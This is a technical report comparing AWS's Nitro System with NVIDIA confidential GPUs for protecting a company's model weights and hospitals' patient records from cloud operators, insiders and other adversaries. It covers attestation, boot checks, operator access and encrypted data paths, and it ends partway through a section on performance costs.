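# AWS Nitro as an alternative to confidential GPUs for AI workloads

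## What has to be protected, and from whom

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out servers, including ones with the GPUs and other chips that run large AI models. It calls a rented server, usually a virtual one, an EC2 instance. Every modern EC2 instance runs on the Nitro System, a combination of add-in cards, a security chip and control software that AWS designed. AWS says this design leaves its staff no way to read the data a customer is processing, even data on a GPU. Some other clouds, including Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, address the same risk with confidential GPUs, which are NVIDIA GPUs running in a mode that encrypts data on its way in and out and produces signed evidence of the GPU's state. Customers use either approach to run secret software or process private data on someone else's machine, and the two differ mainly in whom the customer still has to trust.

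Suppose a company has trained a secret language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 GB, and anyone who copies them has the model. The company plans to run the model on one rented AWS instance with eight GPUs and offer it to hospitals, which will send it patient records to summarise. The company fears theft of the weights, while the hospitals fear exposure of the records to AWS or to the company's own engineers.

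The size of the model affects security as well as cost. The NVIDIA H100s examined in the security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) have 80 GB of memory each, so the weights alone need two of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 183 GB of usable memory on the newer B200, enough for the weights with about 40 GB left for requests in progress. If the company spreads the model evenly over all eight GPUs, each holds 17.5 GB of weights, and the GPUs must constantly exchange intermediate results. Those results derive from patient records, so the links between GPUs need protection too.

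### Data in use

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body at the Linux Foundation, sorts data into three states: at rest in storage, in transit over a network, and in use while a processor works on it. Ordinary encryption protects data well in the first two states. The company can keep its 140 GB file encrypted on disk and send it encrypted to the server, and a thief who takes the disk gets nothing useful. But to run the model, the server has to decrypt the weights and the records into memory. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but the consortium rates its speed as low, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs a lot of arithmetic for every word it produces.

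Who can see the decrypted data depends on how the cloud provider divides its servers into virtual machines. A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer, with its own operating system, but it gets only a share of a physical server's processors and memory. The hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines, assigns memory to them and keeps them separate. In a conventional design, this role lets it read every virtual machine's memory, so whoever controls the hypervisor can read that memory too.

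According to Asad and Grunseid, while an unprotected model runs, host memory and the connecting links hold the prompt, the generated text, the weights, and the KV cache (a running store of intermediate results for the text so far) in plain text. The hypervisor, the host's operating system, another tenant, or a person with physical access might read them. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential AI company, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but their list is uncontroversial as a description of a conventional server. AWS disputes that it describes a Nitro server.

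### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes the need to trust the hypervisor and its owner. The consortium defines a TEE as an environment that provides some level of assurance of three properties. Unauthorised parties cannot view data in use inside it (data confidentiality), and they cannot add, remove or alter that data (data integrity) or the code running there (code integrity). Unauthorised parties can include the hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider and the owner of the hardware.

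The consortium defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested" TEE. The protection has to start in hardware because a breach in any layer of a computer can compromise every layer above it. Encryption is the most common technique, but the definition does not require it. The definition also allows for TEEs in GPUs and network cards as well as in ordinary processors. The same document lists attestation as something a TEE *may* provide, but requires it for confidential computing.

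The TEEs that matter for cloud AI are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. According to Gu and colleagues, each one gets its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data as it is written to memory and decrypts it as it is read back. The hypervisor still schedules the machine and can switch it off, but it can read only ciphertext.

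A remote customer cannot directly observe whether these protections are in place, but can use attestation to check. The verifier, the party that wants assurance, sends the server a fresh challenge. A trusted hardware component collects measurements, which are hashes (short fingerprints) of the running software, and signs them together with the challenge. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with values it already trusts, and confirms that the reply contains its challenge, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

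The company in the example would build its server software once, record the hash, and configure a key service to release the decryption key for the weights only to a machine that attests to that hash. This works well for the company because it wrote the software and knows what the hash stands for. The hospitals can use a matching hash to confirm which program is running, but they still need some reason to believe that the program keeps no copy of their records. The program may also have bugs, and NVIDIA warns in its reference architecture for confidential containers that confidential computing does not protect against vulnerabilities in the application itself.

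### How a confidential GPU works

A CPU's protection ends at the CPU and its private memory. That is tolerable for a disk or a network card, which only has to carry encrypted data. A GPU has to compute on the data, so the weights and records must at some point sit in GPU memory as plain text. NVIDIA therefore had to wall off the GPU's memory and secure the route to it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, give the company's account of the sequence, and Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of the detail by experiment. With the example's weights, it goes like this:

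1. The cloud operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU boots only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, reserves a protected region of its memory and blocks the host from reaching it. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers as an attacker on the host would, 99.78% of the reads came back as zero.
2. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine, and the operator attaches the GPU to it. The GPU cannot do this part alone; it needs TDX or SEV on the CPU side.
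3. NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware inside the GPU agree on secret keys through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method that works even if the host overhears every message.
4. The virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation report. The GPU signs it with a key that traces back to a secret fused into the chip during manufacture. The verifier follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and compares the report's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. The CPU supplies its own signed report about the virtual machine.
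5. If both reports pass, the company's key service releases the key for the weights. The virtual machine decrypts them in its private memory, encrypts them again for the GPU, and puts them in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of shared memory that the host can read but that holds only ciphertext. The GPU fetches them, checks for tampering and decrypts them into its protected region.
6. The GPU computes on the plain text, and the answers return by the same encrypted route. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU destroys the keys and wipes its memory.

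Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted route at about 10 GB per second for each GPU. At that rate, loading all 140 GB onto one B200 would take about 14 seconds, and loading an eighth onto each of eight GPUs in parallel should take about two seconds.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, so the weights in step 6 are in plain text there. They are protected by the block on outside access and by the memory's location inside the GPU's package, where Gu and colleagues consider probing difficult and likely to wreck the chip.

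On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, one confidential virtual machine can use all eight GPUs in a server, but the traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, encrypts this traffic. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of Blackwell servers, found that a tenant can verify the CPU's evidence and the GPU's confidential mode, but cannot yet get attestation of the software that manages the switches between GPUs, or of the routes programmed into them. The company would have to trust that part of the machine, with encryption to limit the damage if it were compromised.

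Confidential GPUs used to be scarce and had a reputation for being slow. In September 2025 *Confidential LLM Inference* found confidential H100s in production only at Azure and Google Cloud. There is now more hardware to choose from. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container architecture list multi-GPU support on the H100, H200 and B200, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a third generation, Rubin, that joins 72 GPUs into a single protected domain. Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of about 3% when serving a large model on eight B200s with a good configuration, and 30 to 40% with a bad one. Their figures come from a firm with an interest in showing low losses, but the paired runs on a single machine look like a fair test. Speed is probably no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential GPUs for serving a model.

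### How AWS divides the problem

AWS uses a looser definition than the consortium. *Confidential computing*, a post on the AWS security blog, applies the term to specialised hardware and firmware that shields a customer's code and data from outsiders during processing. AWS leaves TEEs and attestation out of its definition, and whether Nitro would meet the consortium's is debatable.

The post then describes two "dimensions" of protection. The first is protection from the cloud operator, which AWS calls the most important and the one customers raise most often. The second is the customer's ability to divide its own system into more trusted and less trusted parts, or to work with parties who do not fully trust each other. In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya's transcript of a talk at AWS's annual conference, the speaker says more bluntly that customers want to protect data "from us and from themselves".

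The split is useful because the example needs both kinds of protection. If an AWS technician copies the weights, protection from the operator has failed. That protection does not stop one of the company's own engineers from copying them. The hospitals' worry about the company belongs in the same category as the threat from the engineer, because to AWS the company is the customer and the hospitals are outsiders who have sent it data.

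AWS offers the Nitro System itself as protection from the cloud operator. AWS describes it as "always on", meaning that customers change no code and AWS staff have no mechanism for reaching an instance or the data it sends to a GPU or AI accelerator. To protect data from the customer's own people, AWS offers Nitro Enclaves, which are CPU-only virtual machines with no disk, network or login. Customers can also configure attestation for whole instances to keep their own operators out, using NitroTPM, a virtual security module, and Attestable AMIs, which are machine images with measurements known in advance. The dispute is over who vouches for the barrier against AWS. With a confidential GPU, Intel or AMD and NVIDIA make the chips that keep the cloud operator out and sign the attestation evidence, so the customer has to trust those firms and a good deal of closed firmware. With Nitro, AWS both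 builds the barrier and signs the evidence. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a talk by an AWS vice president, states that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". Few critics would deny that, but many would rather trust someone other than the cloud operator.

AWS has applied the same reasoning to AI since at least April 2024, when AWSInsider (2024) reported its promise that the protection covers model weights and extends to instances with NVIDIA GPUs and with AWS's own Inferentia and Trainium chips. The pitch has hardly changed since. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, chief executive Matt Garman named "enhanced security through Nitro" as a reason to run NVIDIA GPUs on AWS while launching instances with the new Rubin chips.

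### The possible adversaries

Wilson suggests that customers first ask what they are protecting and from whom, and he lists insiders, cloud operators, other tenants and the customer's own administrators. For anyone with valuable model weights or medical records, the list should also include governments and people with physical access to the server. The consortium leaves attacks on availability out of scope, and any cloud operator can shut down a customer's workload.

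- **AWS staff.** An employee with maintenance access might try to read the instance's memory or change the software underneath it. An outsider with a stolen staff account has the same powers as the employee.
- **Other tenants.** Another customer on the same physical server might exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, or a side channel: a clue such as timing, from which an attacker can work out a secret without reading it directly. An instance that takes all eight GPUs probably has few neighbours or none, but somebody else will rent those GPUs next, so the system has to clear their memory.
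- **The customer's administrators.** The company's engineers may be able to log in, copy the weights and read the records, and so may anyone who steals their passwords. For the hospitals, the company as a whole falls under this heading.
- **Someone holding the server.** A technician or thief could pull out memory chips and read what remains on them, tap the wires between components, or plug in a hostile device. The consortium expects confidential computing to address these attacks, and excludes invasive ones such as scraping open a chip. NVIDIA's white paper likewise counts "basic physical attacks" as in scope, yet its container documentation puts most physical attacks out of scope and tells customers to use secure data centres.
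- **A government that orders AWS to act.** Here AWS as a company would be the adversary, perhaps an unwilling one, with its engineers, its signing keys and its ability to install new firmware. Controls that stop an employee from acting alone might not stop that. The consortium's stated aim is to make attacks by a machine's owner not "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that nation states may weigh the costs differently. A government could also put pressure on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, although to read the records on a particular server it would probably need the cloud operator's help as well.

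## How Nitro keeps AWS staff out of a server

An AWS technician trying to steal the company's weights from a running server would have to read them from memory after the instance decrypts them. Before Nitro, anyone with administrator rights on an AWS server could do this. Nitro removes the administrator account and most of the software that came with it, and leaves AWS staff with a limited set of remote commands.

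### The servers AWS used before Nitro

A hypervisor's core job is fairly small. According to AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer*, a chapter of its white paper on Nitro's security, a virtual machine runs most of its instructions directly on the processor, and the hypervisor handles only sensitive ones, such as those that change the processor's control registers. But a virtual machine also needs a disk and a network connection. Conventional hypervisors supply these through device models, programs that imitate hardware and usually need a full operating system to run on. In Xen, the hypervisor EC2 used at first, that operating system runs in a privileged virtual machine called domain 0, or dom0. On early EC2 servers, it was Amazon Linux.

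Dom0 could read the memory of every other virtual machine on the server. *Improving Xen Security through Disaggregation* (Murray, Milos and Hand, 2008) explains why Xen allowed this. To create a virtual machine, software in dom0 loads an operating system kernel from disk, requests memory from the hypervisor, and writes the kernel into it. Xen therefore lets dom0 map another virtual machine's memory into its own, then read and write it directly. Any program with administrator rights in dom0 could do the same. A virtual machine's trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for it to be secure, thus included anything an administrator might run in dom0.

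Checking the software at startup does not help much here. Murray and colleagues describe a server that passes its integrity check. A customer's virtual machine then decrypts a secret, and the administrator starts a malicious program in dom0, maps the customer's memory and copies the secret.

AWS also could not have switched off dom0's access to guest memory. Andrew (2016) answered a user's question about this on the Xen developers' mailing list, in *Possible to prevent dom0 accessing guest memory?*. He wrote that Xen needs this access to build a virtual machine, and that dom0 by default has other ways to alter the hypervisor's code, such as loading a live patch.

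AWS moved dom0's work onto separate hardware, at least as much for performance as for security. *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System*, a post on the Amazon blog All Things Distributed, says Xen and its management software took up as much as 30% of an instance's resources. AWS began designing Nitro in 2012, moved networking onto a card in 2013 and remote storage in 2014, and finished with the C5 instance type in 2017. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* says there has been no dom0 from the C5 on. A stripped-down hypervisor based on KVM, the virtualisation software in Linux, divides up the processors and memory, and the cards handle the remaining work.

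### What each component can reach

*The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024), the white paper that contains these chapters, describes the design. AWS first published the paper in November 2022, and in May 2026 the English edition was still dated February 15, 2024. It therefore predates the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS added to the hypervisor on its Graviton5 servers in June 2026.

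A Nitro server has two parts that AWS keeps separate. Customers' code runs on the main board, which holds the processors and memory. AWS's management software runs mostly on the Nitro Cards, which are small computers with their own processors and firmware (software built into a device). The cards share a case and power supply with the main board and connect to it over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards. A private network that the main board cannot use also connects the cards to each other.

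Some of the cards handle input and output. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes one for networking, one for remote disks and one for drives inside the server. Each looks to the instance like an ordinary network adapter or disk. The cards encrypt outgoing data and keep the encryption keys in their own protected memory, where neither AWS operators nor customer code on the main processors can reach them. The cards receive the data before it is encrypted, so a company that prefers not to rely on them can encrypt its files in the instance's operating system first.

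Network encryption has limits that matter for the hospitals' records. According to the French edition of the white paper (AWS, 2024), traffic between two instances is encrypted only if both are of supported types, in the same region, and on the same private network or linked ones, and if the traffic does not pass through a device such as a load balancer. Xebia's *Security Benefits of the Nitro Architecture*, a consultancy's notes on an AWS conference session, adds that traffic to instances without Nitro is not encrypted. A public AI service will probably sit behind a load balancer, so the company should run its own encrypted connection all the way to the instance.

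The Nitro Controller manages the other Nitro cards. It stores the firmware for the whole server on an encrypted drive, and every management command from AWS must pass through it. It is also the server's root of trust, so every later security check depends on its integrity. (Wilson's slides call the Nitro Security Chip the root of trust, but in the white paper the chip only extends the Controller's authority to the main board.) The Controller can start and stop instances and replace firmware, which makes it the most powerful component in the server.

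The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board between the processors and the board's firmware storage, and it intercepts any attempt to write to that storage. It also controls the reset pins of the main processors and of the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small auxiliary computer that many servers use for remote management. The chip is especially important for bare metal instances, where AWS rents out a whole server without a hypervisor. The customer's code fully controls the processors on these instances, and without the chip it might leave altered firmware on the server for the next customer.

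The Nitro Hypervisor runs on the main processors, next to the customers' code. It assigns memory, processor cores and devices, including GPUs, to each instance. AWS left out network software, a general-purpose file system, drivers for peripheral devices and a shell (a prompt for typing commands), all of which an intruder or administrator would look for in a normal system. An attacker who found a bug in the hypervisor would have few tools to work with.

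The hypervisor is still the component best placed to read the weights, as on any server without a TEE. AWS says in the French edition that the Nitro Hypervisor keeps instances' memory out of its own address space, so its code normally has no address for the weights. AWS presents this as a defence against a processor flaw, L1 Terminal Fault, but it should also make accidental leaks less likely. It protects less against a malicious version of the hypervisor, which could presumably map that memory itself. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, most of the hypervisor on Graviton5 no longer has direct access to customers' memory, and only the small new component handles it.

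### From power-on to a running instance

The Controller has to establish that its own software is genuine before it can check anything else. AWS describes the sequence for its most recent hardware:

1. The Security Chip holds the main processors and the BMC in reset, so they cannot run any code yet.
2. The Controller's processor starts from its boot ROM, a small program that AWS fixes in the chip during manufacture. This program measures and verifies the first stage of firmware, which sits in flash memory attached to the Controller.
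3. A trusted platform module (TPM), a tamper-resistant chip for keys and measurements, records the measurements of the boot code and then of further firmware. The TPM has previously signed a reference set of measurements, and the Controller compares the new ones with it.
4. If the measurements match, keys locked in the TPM unlock the data that the Controller needs to continue. If they differ, the data stays encrypted, and AWS's system takes the server out of service before it can host any customer.
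5. The Controller checks the main board's BIOS (the first software the main processors run), the BMC's firmware, and all other system firmware.
6. The Controller tells the Security Chip to release the processors and the BMC, which start from the firmware it has just checked.
7. The Controller presents a read-only boot drive to the main board, containing a signed copy of the hypervisor. The hypervisor loads from it and waits for commands.
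8. When the company launches its instance, the Controller tells the hypervisor which cores, memory and devices to assign, and the company's operating system starts.

A server should therefore not start if someone has swapped the firmware on its flash chip. A bug in the genuine boot code could still let an attacker in, and AWS could not patch a bug in the ROM after manufacture. AWS says it used formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about code, to verify that the initial boot code is memory-safe, meaning that it never reads or writes outside the memory intended for it. Memory safety is useful, but much narrower than Amazon's claim in All Things Distributed that formal verification "proves the Nitro System has no bugs".

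These checks resemble attestation, but AWS runs them for its own use. The Controller compares the firmware with values that AWS approved, and the boot sequence does not include sending the result to a customer. AWS does let customers attest their own instances, but according to its *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, AWS controls the initial boot code and keeps the registers for that code at constant values.

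### Getting the weights onto the server

Suppose the company keeps its weights on an encrypted EBS volume, a virtual disk that the server reaches over AWS's network. A data key encrypts the volume, and a second key, which stays inside AWS's key storage service, AWS KMS, encrypts the data key. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* follows a request to attach such a volume to a running instance. It is the white paper's most detailed example of how a secret passes through AWS's systems without AWS staff seeing it.

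The company sends the request, and AWS's control plane (the services that launch, stop and configure customers' resources) checks that the company has permission to make it. The control plane then sends KMS the encrypted data key and a public key that identifies the Nitro server. KMS checks that the company has recently authorised the use of its key, decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the server's public key and sends it over an encrypted connection. Only the Nitro Card in that server has the matching private key. The card decrypts the data key and holds it in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, for as long as the volume stays attached.

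An employee who intercepted the message on its way to the server would get only ciphertext. But KMS receives the server's public key from the control plane, so the scheme seems to depend on the control plane supplying the key of a genuine server. The scheme also protects the weights only until the instance reads them into memory. After that, their safety depends on what AWS staff can make the server do.

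### What a maintenance engineer can do

An administrator of an ordinary Linux server logs in over SSH, the standard tool for remote login, and becomes the "root" user, who can read and change everything. According to All Things Distributed, Nitro has no equivalent of SSH or the root user. AWS staff work through administrative APIs, which are fixed commands that one program can send to another.

AWS does not list these APIs in the white paper, but it does name a few of the commands, including starting and stopping an instance. Suppose an engineer needs to stop the company's instance because the server has a hardware fault. AWS's description implies roughly this sequence:

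1. The engineer submits the request to the control plane, since there is no account on the server to log in to.
2. A control plane service calls the relevant API on the Nitro Controller, over an encrypted and dedicated network. AWS permits each service only the operations it needs for its job, so a service that collects performance figures should be unable to stop an instance.
3. The Controller verifies the caller's identity cryptographically, checks its permissions and the values it has sent, and logs the action.
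4. The Controller sends the stop command to the hypervisor over a private channel. On a bare metal server, which has no hypervisor, it uses the BMC and the Security Chip.
5. The hypervisor stops the instance and returns a result. The control plane collects the log later.

The engineer has interrupted the hospitals' service but has not seen a patient record, provided AWS has described the APIs correctly. AWS states that none of the APIs gives an operator access to customer data on the server. If even one command could dump memory, the engineer could have read the records.

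Step 3 is an obvious target for attack because the Controller reads messages from a network. AWS says it has proved that the code for parsing those messages is free from memory safety errors, whatever input it receives. The proof covers malformed messages that might otherwise be used to take over the Controller, but not well-formed commands from someone who has obtained the right permissions.

The restrictions make some faults harder for AWS to debug, which makes the restrictions more believable. In the white paper's chapter on operator access, AWS acknowledges that its engineers sometimes cannot debug a subtle fault on the server where it occurs. They have to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware that runs no production workloads.

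AWS also restricts which components can initiate communication. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller, and the Controller waits for commands from the control plane. Neither ever contacts the layer above it first, even to send logs and performance figures, which the control plane collects by polling the Controller at intervals. The input and output cards still carry customers' own traffic. Any unexpected outgoing message from the hypervisor or the Controller therefore points to a bug or a break-in, and AWS says it has designed EC2 to contain the problem and raise an alarm.

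The passive rule mainly helps against an intruder who has broken out of one customer's instance and wants to reach the rest of AWS. It helps less against AWS staff, because their commands arrive by the permitted route. The logs are more useful against staff, because they make it harder for an employee to misuse a command without leaving a trace. However, the logs go to AWS, and in the white paper AWS describes no way for customers to inspect them.

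### How new code reaches a running server

An engineer who cannot read memory with the existing commands might try to add one that can. That would require changing Nitro's firmware, which AWS does routinely.

AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* says that each change must be reviewed by at least one other member of the engineering team or another stakeholder, and by an experienced EC2 engineer from a dedicated review programme. The EC2 team and AWS's separate security team also both review significant changes for security. The code then has to pass automated checks that AWS says nobody can bypass. An automated pipeline builds the software, tests it and signs it with a private key accessible only through the pipeline, which logs each use of the key. A separate deployment system releases the signed software in waves across AWS's data centres and automatically rolls it back if it behaves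 abnormally.

According to Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, no employee can deploy code directly onto a host, which is one of the statements that the security firm NCC Group reviewed for AWS. A dishonest engineer would have to slip a memory-reading function past at least two colleagues, or persuade them to join in. A thief with one engineer's password would face much the same obstacle. This protects against a single insider much better than dom0 did, where one administrator could run any program.

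AWS carries out the last step while customers' instances are running. It can update each Nitro Card separately and replace the entire hypervisor in place, with what it calls "near-imperceptible" effects on performance. This helps security because AWS can fix a flaw on every server without waiting for customers to restart. But it also lets AWS change the software guarding the company's weights while the weights are in memory, probably without the company noticing. Andrew listed live patching among the powers that made Xen's dom0 so hard to restrain. AWS has kept the power to replace the running hypervisor, but has moved it from each machine's administrator to a central pipeline that AWS controls.

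### The exact wording of the claim

AWS states in its white paper that "by design the Nitro System has no operator access". It then says there is "no mechanism for any system or person to" do any of the following:

- **"log in to EC2 Nitro hosts"**. A host is the physical server underneath the instances. The company's own engineers can still log in to their instance if they have set it up that way.
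- **"access the memory of EC2 instances"**. For an AI workload this is the most important part, since it covers the decrypted weights, the prompts and the answers in the server's main memory. The phrase does not mention a GPU's own memory.
- **access "customer data stored on local encrypted instance storage"**. This refers to drives inside the server, which the Nitro Card encrypts.
- **access data on "remote encrypted EBS volumes"**. The word "encrypted" matters here, because the promise does not extend to a volume that the customer has left unencrypted.

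A Nitro Card handles each disk block before encrypting it, so "any system" cannot be quite literal. AWS presumably means any system outside the server's own protected components. For maintenance, the white paper says that even operators "with the highest privileges" can use only the administrative APIs, and that "no AWS operator can bypass these controls and protections".

The claim has changed little since then. Liguori extends it to data in use, which he says no person "or even service" from AWS can access. Wilson's 2026 slides omit the word "encrypted" before "EBS volumes", which the white paper includes. A customer should rely on the white paper's narrower version and encrypt every volume.

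The claim does not mention the messages an instance can print to its console. A Nitro Card exposes the console as a serial port so that customers can troubleshoot through EC2. If the company's software wrote prompts to the console when it hit an error, the prompts would leave the instance's memory, so the company should keep secrets out of those messages.

AWS also says in the white paper's closing notice that the paper creates no commitments or warranties, and that the practices it describes may change without notice. Wilson points to the AWS service terms for the binding promise.

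### What the hardware enforces

AWS accurately calls the limits on its operators "technical restrictions", but some are harder to change than others. Some follow from the server's physical layout, while others are features of firmware that AWS writes, signs and can replace. The table separates the two kinds, using AWS's description of each restriction.

| Attempt | What the hardware contributes | What depends on AWS |
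|---|---|---|
| Start a server with altered firmware | Boot code fixed in the chip, keys locked in the TPM, and reset pins that hold back the processors | Which firmware counts as genuine |
| Rewrite the main board's firmware from its processors | The Security Chip sits in the path | The Controller's firmware, which sets the rules for the chip |
| Send data out from the hypervisor | The main board reaches AWS's network only through the Nitro Cards | The cards' firmware, which has to refuse the message |
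| Obtain the key to an encrypted volume | Secure key storage in the card's own chip | KMS, the control plane, and firmware that does not export the key |
| Read an instance's memory over the network | No direct connection between the network and the main board | A hypervisor and APIs with no command for it |
| Install a hypervisor that reads memory | A chain of signature checks that starts in hardware | The signing key, the reviewers and the deployment system |

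The last two rows matter most for the weights. Nitro's design keeps people away from the hypervisor, but customers must still trust the hypervisor itself. Nothing in the white paper suggests that the hardware would stop an AWS-signed hypervisor from reading an instance's memory. Such a hypervisor would pass every boot check, because the checks establish only that AWS approved the software. Under TDX or SEV-SNP, the hypervisor could read only ciphertext.

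Nitro's hardware makes it much harder for a lone employee, an intruder or another customer to change the software on a server. Whether that software protects the customer's privacy depends on AWS's engineering and its control of the signing key.

Protection against physical access depends even more on procedure. Encryption should protect the firmware on the Controller's drive if someone steals the drive. But AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, cameras, intrusion detection and visitor escorts as the protection against people who could get close to a running server. Staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the data centre floor. AWS logs and audits their visits, and withdraws their access when they no longer need it for their work.

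## How far the protection reaches on GPU and Trainium instances

In its white paper, AWS promises that nobody can access "the memory of EC2 instances". But once a model is running, its weights sit mostly in GPU memory. AWS made a separate promise for that case in an April 2024 post about generative AI, writing that no Amazon employee has any mechanism for entering a Nitro instance or reaching the data a customer sends to a GPU or AI accelerator. AWS applied this promise to every Nitro-based instance, including the P4, P5, G5 and G6 types, which have NVIDIA GPUs, and the types with its own AI chips, Inferentia and Trainium.

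On its confidential computing page, AWS now writes "any AWS operator" instead of "any Amazon employee" but otherwise keeps almost the same wording. Read literally, both versions cover the data a customer sends to the GPU but not what the GPU computes from it, such as the KV cache or a patient's summary. AWS presumably means to include those too, since they sit in the same memory. On its Nitro product page, AWS makes the broader claim that Nitro "prohibits all administrative access". This is less precise than the white paper, which describes a set of administrative commands that staff can use.

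In the 2024 post, AWS set three goals for AI infrastructure, according to AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts*. The first was to keep the operator away from customers' data, which AWS said Nitro already did. The second was to let customers keep data from their own staff, which AWS said they could do with AWS KMS and Nitro Enclaves. Enclaves have no GPU, however. The third was to encrypt every externally accessible link between the devices in an AI server. AWS had not yet done this, but it planned to build an "end-to-end encrypted flow" with NVIDIA's then-new Blackwell system, the GB200 NVL72, and with its own Trainium2 chip.

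### The route from disk to GPU

Suppose the company launches an instance with eight GPUs and loads its 140 GB of weights from an encrypted EBS volume. The weights reach the GPUs over PCIe. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results over NVLink, an NVIDIA connection that is faster than PCIe. The table compares this data path with the one on a Blackwell server in confidential mode.

| Place | Ordinary EC2 GPU instance | Confidential Blackwell GPU |
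|---|---|---|
| Disk | Encrypted, under the customer's KMS key | Encrypted, under a key the customer controls |
| Main memory | Encrypted on recent processors, but without a key for each instance | Encrypted with a separate key for each virtual machine |
| PCIe to the GPU | Isolated; AWS documents no encryption | Encrypted with keys that the virtual machine and GPU agree |
| GPU memory | Isolated by Nitro | Isolated by the GPU's own firmware |
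| NVLink between GPUs | Isolated; AWS documents no encryption | Encrypted by the GPUs |
| Network to other servers | Encrypted by the Nitro Cards on supported routes | Encrypted by the customer's software |

**Main memory.** AWS says it always encrypts instance memory on servers with its Graviton2, AMD's Milan, Intel's Ice Lake, or later processors. Older GPU instance types, such as P4, may predate these chips, so customers using them should check the processor. AWS adds that instances with AMD's SEV-SNP switched on use "an instance-specific key", which implies that other instances do not. A description of the M6a instance type from SoftwareOne, a software reseller, is more explicit, naming the feature as AMD's Transparent Single Key Memory Encryption.

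The memory controller uses a single encryption key for the whole server, so it decrypts data for any software running on the processor, including the hypervisor. This encryption protects the weights from a thief who pulls out a memory module, but unlike TDX or SEV-SNP, it doesn't protect them from a malicious hypervisor.

NVIDIA encrypts traffic to the GPU only in confidential mode. Without that mode, the driver sends the weights over the PCIe bus unencrypted. Nitro protects them there only by controlling what else can reach the bus, and AWS relies on physical security to keep people from probing the board.

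Encryption slows this link, but the company would notice the delay mainly at startup. On a B200 server, Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB per second into the GPU in normal mode and 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode. The confidential figure is well below the 10 GB per second they found in a separate test of large transfers. If each of the eight GPUs loads 17.5 GB of weights in parallel, loading takes five seconds instead of about a third of a second.

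Nitro and confidential GPUs are most alike in how they protect GPU memory, because the GPU has to compute on unencrypted data either way. Both probably rely on access control. Asad and Grunseid describe confidential mode as keeping data encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the mode encrypts includes PCIe copies, the command channel to the GPU and NVLink traffic, not GPU memory.

Confidential GPUs and Nitro differ in what enforces the protection. In confidential mode, firmware signed by NVIDIA blocks the host's requests. On an EC2 instance, the GPU presumably accepts requests from whatever controls its PCIe connection, which the Nitro Hypervisor determines. AWS advertises live Nitro updates for its Blackwell machines, the P6-B200 and P6e-GB200, so it can replace the hypervisor on those machines too while the GPUs are working.

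**NVLink.** NVIDIA encrypts NVLink traffic only in confidential mode, and only from Blackwell on. The encryption matters more on larger machines. To tap the link inside a single server, someone would have to open the case. The P6e-GB200 joins up to 72 GPUs in one NVLink domain that spans a rack, which gives someone in the data centre more places to tap it. That may be why AWS chose this system for its encrypted flow.

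The company's model fits in one machine, but larger models run across several. Nitro has a practical advantage for these larger models because the Nitro Cards already encrypt traffic between instances that meet AWS's conditions. Customers should confirm that those conditions cover traffic over the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), the AWS network interface for large AI jobs.

Confidential GPUs currently handle data transfers between servers badly. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Data must instead go from the GPU to its server's CPU, then to the other server's CPU, then to the other GPU. This particularly hurts services that read prompts on one group of servers and write answers on another, because the KV cache has to move between them quickly. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown, but they expect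 a new standard called TDISP to remove the need for this longer route once hardware supports it. TDISP brings devices such as network cards inside the protected boundary.

### What confidential GPUs cost in speed

AWS's main practical argument is that Nitro's protection is always on and needs no changes to customers' code. This argument is stronger the more trouble confidential GPUs are to use. Published measurements of how much they reduce throughput (the amount of text a server produces per second) range from almost nothing to about 40%.

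The worst figures come from a demanding test in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which ran several language models on one H100 and swapped them in and out of GPU memory as requests arrived. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher in normal mode, mainly because confidential mode has to encrypt and decrypt a model each time it loads.

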